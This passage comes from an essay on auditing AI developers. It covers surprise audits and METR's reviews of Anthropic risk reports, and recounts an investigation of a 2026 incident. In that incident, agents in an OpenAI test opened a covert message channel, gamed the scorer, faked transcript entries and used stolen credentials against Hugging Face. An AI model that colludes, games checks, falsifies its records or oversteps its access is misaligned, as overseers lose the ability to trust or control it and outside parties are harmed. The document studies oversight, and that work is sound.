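The auditors also need security clearance in advance. If they apply for passes and accounts on the morning of the audit, they may wait for days, and the application will alert people to the audit. Charnock and colleagues expect that arranging access in advance would speed up investigations after an incident, and this matters even more for an audit without notice. The auditors should use their accounts for routine work all year, so that logging in for the audit doesn't look unusual. The developer can clear outside evaluators in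 the same way and agree with them beforehand what they may take off the premises.

Someone outside the audited management chain, such as an accounting firm, should choose the audit date at random. If a draw each morning decides whether the audit starts that day, nobody can leak the date in advance. This requires a small team to be ready every working day. The team needs only enough people to secure the records and hold the first interviews, since specialists can arrive later in the week.

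| Time | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 8.00 | The accounting firm makes the draw and calls the chief audit executive, who opens a log of who knows | Any warning before this is impossible |
| 8.15 | Auditors stop automatic deletion and copy logs, approvals, test results, minutes and work messages to storage that the audited teams cannot change | Nobody can repair the records later |
| 9.00 | The chief audit executive informs the chief executive and the heads of the audited teams | Staff learn that the audit is genuine and authorised |
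| 9.15 | The firm draws 20 release decisions and the people to interview | Nobody could know earlier which files would matter |
| 10.00 to 17.00 | Auditors interview people separately about the same decisions | Colleagues have no evening in which to agree on a story |
| 17.00 | Auditors send the named director a list of missing records, refusals and delays | The board hears about obstruction the same day |

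In the interviews, the auditors should ask each person what evidence they saw before approving Heron, when they saw it and who contacted them about it. Honest people remember events differently, so small contradictions mean little. It is more worrying if a committee member cannot remember the test results behind an approval, or if three people use the same unusual phrase. Staff should be able to correct their answers in writing the next day.

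The auditors then compare the 20 decisions with the copied records and look for the warning signs of informal bypassing. The log of who knew about the audit should record each person's name, when they learned of it and who told them. The log may discourage gossip, and it gives investigators somewhere to start if the news gets out.

### How surprise gets lost

An auditor can unintentionally tip off a friend about an audit, for example by suddenly cancelling lunch with somebody on Heron's team. The on-call auditors should therefore have no close ties to the teams they may visit. If the audit covers several teams, the auditors should start with all of them at once. Otherwise, the teams visited later will be warned, as the restaurants in Las Vegas were.

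If auditors always avoid December, the summer holidays and the weeks before a launch, staff will soon work out when they won't be audited. Managers will probably ask for a ban on audits before launches, which is when they gain most from skipping a review. A better rule would let the named director postpone the interviews by up to 48 hours in a real emergency, while the auditors still copy the records immediately.

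Teams also learn what a particular auditor looks for. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that inspectors new to a Florida restaurant reported 27 per cent more violations than returning inspectors, before any adjustment for other differences. They attribute the gap partly to restaurants adapting to each inspector's tastes and partly to inspectors paying more attention the first time. The firm that draws the audit date at random could also draw the lead auditor.

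Lawyers can have good reasons to delay access. For example, if a company shows its lawyers' advice to outsiders, it may lose the right to keep that advice out of court. But if a lawyer has to read every file first, a surprise audit may be delayed by two weeks. To avoid this delay, the auditors could copy everything on the first morning and seal the disputed files. An independent lawyer would then decide within two working days which of those files they may open, and the auditors would report how long each request took.

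Managers may also try to control what the auditors see after they arrive. Scanlan and colleagues describe hospitals that put their most compliant staff on duty, distracted the inspectors or built friendly relations with them. At an AI developer, managers might offer a long demonstration of Heron's newest safeguards. The auditors can politely decline, because they already know from the draw which files and people they need.

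### Testing for leaks

Some developers will fix audit dates further ahead, perhaps because they have to book outside specialists. They can test whether the dates leak by comparing the three working days before each audit with nine other three-day periods chosen at random from the same quarter. For each period, an analyst counts late signatures, edits to old test reports and deleted messages.

If nothing leaked, the period before the audit should be the busiest of the ten periods compared about one time in ten. The chance of this happening before four or more of eight audits without a leak is about 0.5 per cent. An approaching launch could also cause a burst of activity, so the comparison periods should be equally close to launches. If the pattern remains, the next step is to check the log of who knew about the audit.

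With a draw each morning, the remaining danger is that news of the audit spreads during the day. If the auditors cannot start everywhere at once, they can visit the teams in random order and compare early and late results over several audits. If the teams they visit last consistently do better, the news probably reached them in time to fix something.

Gaps in the records may also be suspicious. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou) tests whether pollution monitors shut down on days when local governments expected bad air. Auditors could similarly check whether gaps in Heron's logs coincide with the team's riskiest experiments. This would find some concealment that a surprise audit alone would miss, if a separate record shows when the experiments took place.

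A sharper test would be to give one person a false date and see whether anyone prepares for it. The Danish researchers misled hospitals about the date, but the hospitals had agreed to take part in a trial or had chosen it over a scheduled inspection. In a company, the information probably wouldn't justify the loss of trust from lying to colleagues.

### The cost in time and trust

A surprise audit saves the time that staff would have spent preparing. Danish doctors had complained that preparing for inspections took them away from patients. In the trial, the unannounced visits seemed no more inconvenient than the announced ones. Hospital managers and staff gave positive feedback, though it might have been less positive if the results had counted.

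Suppose each audit at Heron's developer involves ten people, who each spend an hour in an interview and lose another hour to the interruption. Two engineers also spend a day each explaining the logs. That makes 36 hours, or four and a half working days, per audit, and about 18 days a year for four audits. The developer can spare this time, but most of it may come from the same few people, possibly during a launch.

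Continuous measurement can remove the need for surprise, though it often costs more. Zou cites 1993 figures of about $41,000 a year to run a pollution monitor every day and $21,000 to run one every sixth day. For Heron's developer, the software check for missing approvals should be cheap to run once it is built.

Staff may take an unannounced visit as an accusation. Choosing teams at random makes this less likely, because staff can see that the auditors did not pick the team out of suspicion. The board should also keep these audits separate from investigations of individuals. If security staff used the interviews to search for people who talk to journalists, employees would stop answering candidly. Some may already be wary after the dismissals at OpenAI. Because an audit takes up a day of the team's work, the auditors should tell the team within a week what they found, including what worked.

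## What reviews have found and whether developers acted on it

A surprise audit or an embedded evaluator is worth the trouble only if somebody acts on the result. The board of Heron's developer could judge any review, internal or external, by four questions:

1. Did it find something that the developer had missed or understated?
2. Did the finding reach the public?
3. Did a decision change?
4. Would the same thing have happened without the review?

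A review that finds nothing new has not necessarily failed, because there may have been nothing to find. When a review does lead to a change, rewording a risk report matters much less than delaying Heron. It is hardest to establish what the developer would have done anyway. It would help if the release committee wrote down a provisional decision before reading each review. If it then changed its mind on three of 12 releases, the board would have a rough measure of what the reviews achieved. The count would miss any release that the team had already delayed because it knew a review was coming.

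Most of the public evidence comes from METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and investigated the Hugging Face break-in in 2026.

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic's first report of this kind covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's models to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

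METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) broadly agrees with Anthropic's report and describes a correction that METR's questions prompted. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it trained its models, including that training had not penalised a model for writing about deception or similar misbehaviour in its chain of thought. Such a penalty can teach a model to stop writing about its misbehaviour without stopping the misbehaviour. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

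METR still thought that Claude Opus 4 could have learned to act on bad motives without stating them, and that Anthropic was too confident in tests the model might recognise as tests. METR accepted the conclusion largely because the model was not capable enough to do much damage. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points.

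The redactions were small and mostly concerned training methods, and METR judged them justified. However, METR could not directly verify some of the figures it received, and by the time it published the review, it had managed to interview only one employee to check Anthropic's answers. Its agreement therefore depended heavily on the company's honesty.

Anthropic probably would not have made the correction without METR, since the company had already given its first answer and had no other obvious reason to look again. The correction changed what Anthropic told the public but did not affect whether anyone could use the model.

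### The February 2026 report

Anthropic argued in its next report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that a model able to do AI researchers' work could speed up progress so much that nobody has time to check whether the next model is safe.

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they could no longer rule much out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults:

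- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent and someone who thought it was 45 per cent would have given the same answer.
- The survey told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule a danger level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Five people at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.
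- Sixteen people is a small sample, and METR's own experiments had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Even polite follow-ups can bias a survey if they give only the people with alarming answers a chance to reconsider.

Anthropic had tried to show that the model could not fully automate research. METR also objected that, even if this was true, progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

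METR found that the evidence did not support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen nothing else. It still agreed, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This verdict is more useful than a simple pass because the developer learns that the same argument may fail for the next model.

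Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact anything. METR published two versions. One assessed the report as it stood, and the other took account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, including to the miscounted answer. METR (2026) had done the same in March with its review of a sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Other evaluators should also publish both versions, because readers who see only the corrected text cannot tell what the review achieved.

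METR's review of Opus 4.6 came too late to affect the release. METR started work on 6 March and published on 8 May, when customers had been using the model for months.

### The August 2026 report and the speed of research

By August, partial automation had become the main issue. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research, though it is unclear whether METR's criticism had anything to do with this. The company said in its August Risk Report that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress, and invited METR to examine the claim, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

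METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, and had access to scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

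The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but with a lot of uncertainty.

Employees' own estimates were much higher. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that some said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and that METR treated this as very weak evidence. One problem is that a company as a whole speeds up less than the tasks AI helps with most. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster but leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster.

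The index may also exaggerate real progress, because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research.

METR agreed in a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

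Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It admitted that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. The missing evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

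Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that explaining what drove the acceleration could show competitors how to go faster. This is a better reason for redaction than trade secrecy, because faster progress is the danger METR was measuring. But it does not rule out showing the full text to a second evaluator or a government, and Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress should demand to see it.

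On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The declaration matters because, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic planned by that point to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity inside its AI development.

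METR may have hastened this declaration, but Anthropic was already moving toward it. Anthropic had published estimates of at least 1.5 times with Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times with Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models, whose scores Anthropic already had. METR's clearest contribution was to inform the public. It had not set out to find this result, and Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration.

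METR reviewed another part of the August report with much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the danger that models pursue goals their developer did not intend. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic again had a veto and made no redactions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the review questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

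### The Hugging Face investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and the company had deactivated the main model involved.

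METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the attack began. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

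Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden codes without solving the tasks. Their messages and reasoning show that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the codes, so they organised projects to deceive it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on this check. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

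Agents had also learned to fake entries in their own transcripts, which then showed different commands from the ones they had run. The investigators found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, always on a small scale. Auditors should therefore compare transcripts with records that the agents cannot change.

The investigators published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. METR said that the report marks every place where OpenAI removed information important to the conclusions.

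It is hard to separate what the outsiders discovered from what OpenAI already knew. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outsiders' work informed the company's analysis, but OpenAI was investigating at the same time. The incident was also public before they arrived, and OpenAI disclosed more at Black Hat, a security conference, about a week after they started, as Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* recalls. One clear effect is that OpenAI raised the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300 because of gaps they pointed out.

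OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover how well the company's safeguards had worked, whether its own investigation was sound or whether its planned fixes would be enough. The report therefore explains in detail what the agents did, but not why OpenAI failed to stop them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

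### When AI agents do the reading

The investigators could not have read the evidence themselves, because the transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens. So the investigators gave most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

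These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Other errors made the behaviour look less serious than it was. An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The agent that summarised this episode did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second agent, asked to check the summary, said it might have overstated the problem. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt's judgement that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

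GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models the team was investigating, which an accountant would call a self-review threat. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

The team still thought that AI had let it understand the incident far faster than it could have alone, and that a similar investigation by hand would have been impossible in the time available. The findings that the team could test against the raw data are more trustworthy. For example, it traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. Its account of the agents' motives depends more on summaries that nobody fully checked.

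A reviewer of Heron could plant a few known incidents in the transcripts and count how many the agents find. The reviewer could also use another developer's model, running it on a sealed computer so that no secrets leak. People should then reread a random sample of the passages the agents marked as harmless. If they reread 60 and found no mistakes, the agents could still be wrong about nearly 5 per cent of such passages, which could be thousands of passages in a large collection.

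### What internal review missed and what it caught

OpenAI's internal checks had failed in several places before the attack on Hugging Face. The company had unknowingly given agents impossible tasks and had put supposedly isolated agents on a system that let them communicate. The agents used a message board for more than two days before the attack began, and nobody stopped them. Researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI acknowledged that the models were running with reduced safeguards. Two employees had warned about poor monitoring during tests months before the attack. An audit of the test environment might have found these weaknesses without testing any model.

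Anthropic also initially overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company disclosed the gap in its own August report and raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

In July, after using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the set in August while collecting material for METR's review, so preparing for the review exposed the mistake before METR had read the material. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million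 transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Outside tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems for monitoring AI agents also found new weaknesses in 2026, as METR reported.

The clearest known success of internal review was at OpenAI. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

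None of METR's reviews is known to have stopped a release. The decision is also evidence against the fear that safety staff would lose all their leverage when OpenAI merged them with the research department. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that month. It was under intense scrutiny after the break-in, and customers do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A harder test of internal review would be a dangerous model that works perfectly for paying customers.

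### Why the published reviews are a biased sample

Developers agreed to all of these external reviews. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz examined the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's work therefore depended on the company's invitation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment in early 2026, which did not cover developers that stayed out.

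Published reviews can understate how common serious problems are, because developers choose whether to be reviewed. Suppose four of ten developers have good safety teams and invite a reviewer, who finds a serious problem at one of them. The other six refuse, and four of those have a serious problem. A reader of the published reviews would think that a quarter of developers have serious problems, when half do. Reviews can also overstate the rate, because a developer may invite outsiders only after a disaster, as OpenAI did.

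Successful reviews can go unnoticed. If Heron's engineers repair the monitoring system because an evaluator is coming, the evaluator finds that it works and reports no problem with it. A private warning may stop a release that the public never knew about. Failed reviews are easier to notice when they end in an incident, so a list of famous cases probably makes review look less useful than it is.

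Nobody has compared similar developers with and without external review, as economists did with factories in Gujarat. A developer could randomly choose which of its smaller releases get an outside review, but it would learn slowly. If it reviewed six of 12 releases and later found serious faults in one of those six and three of the others, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of review about 27 per cent of the time. Several developers would have to pool their results for years, and until they do, the last column of the table is mostly a matter of judgement.

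| Review | Did it find something missed or understated? | Did the finding reach the public? | Did a decision change? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 pilot review of Anthropic | Yes, training pressure on the chain of thought | Yes | Anthropic corrected its report | Probably not; it had first called the pressure negligible |
| METR on automated research, February 2026 report | Yes, a weak survey and a miscounted answer | Yes, without redactions | METR expected corrections to the text; no known effect on the release | Probably not |
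| METR on misalignment, August 2026 report | It questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low | Yes, without redactions | None known | Does not apply |
| METR on automated research, August 2026 report, with the November assessment | Yes, faster progress and a threshold that models had plausibly crossed | Main conclusions yes, most of the key evidence no | Anthropic declared five days later that it had met the threshold | Quite possibly, but perhaps later |
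| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face break-in | Yes, gaps in the data; unclear how much else was new to OpenAI | Yes, with redactions | OpenAI supplied more data; no known change to its safeguards | Unclear, since OpenAI was also investigating |
| OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, the model fell short of alignment standards | In outline | OpenAI shelved the release | Probably not without the tests, though scrutiny and customers also gave it reasons |
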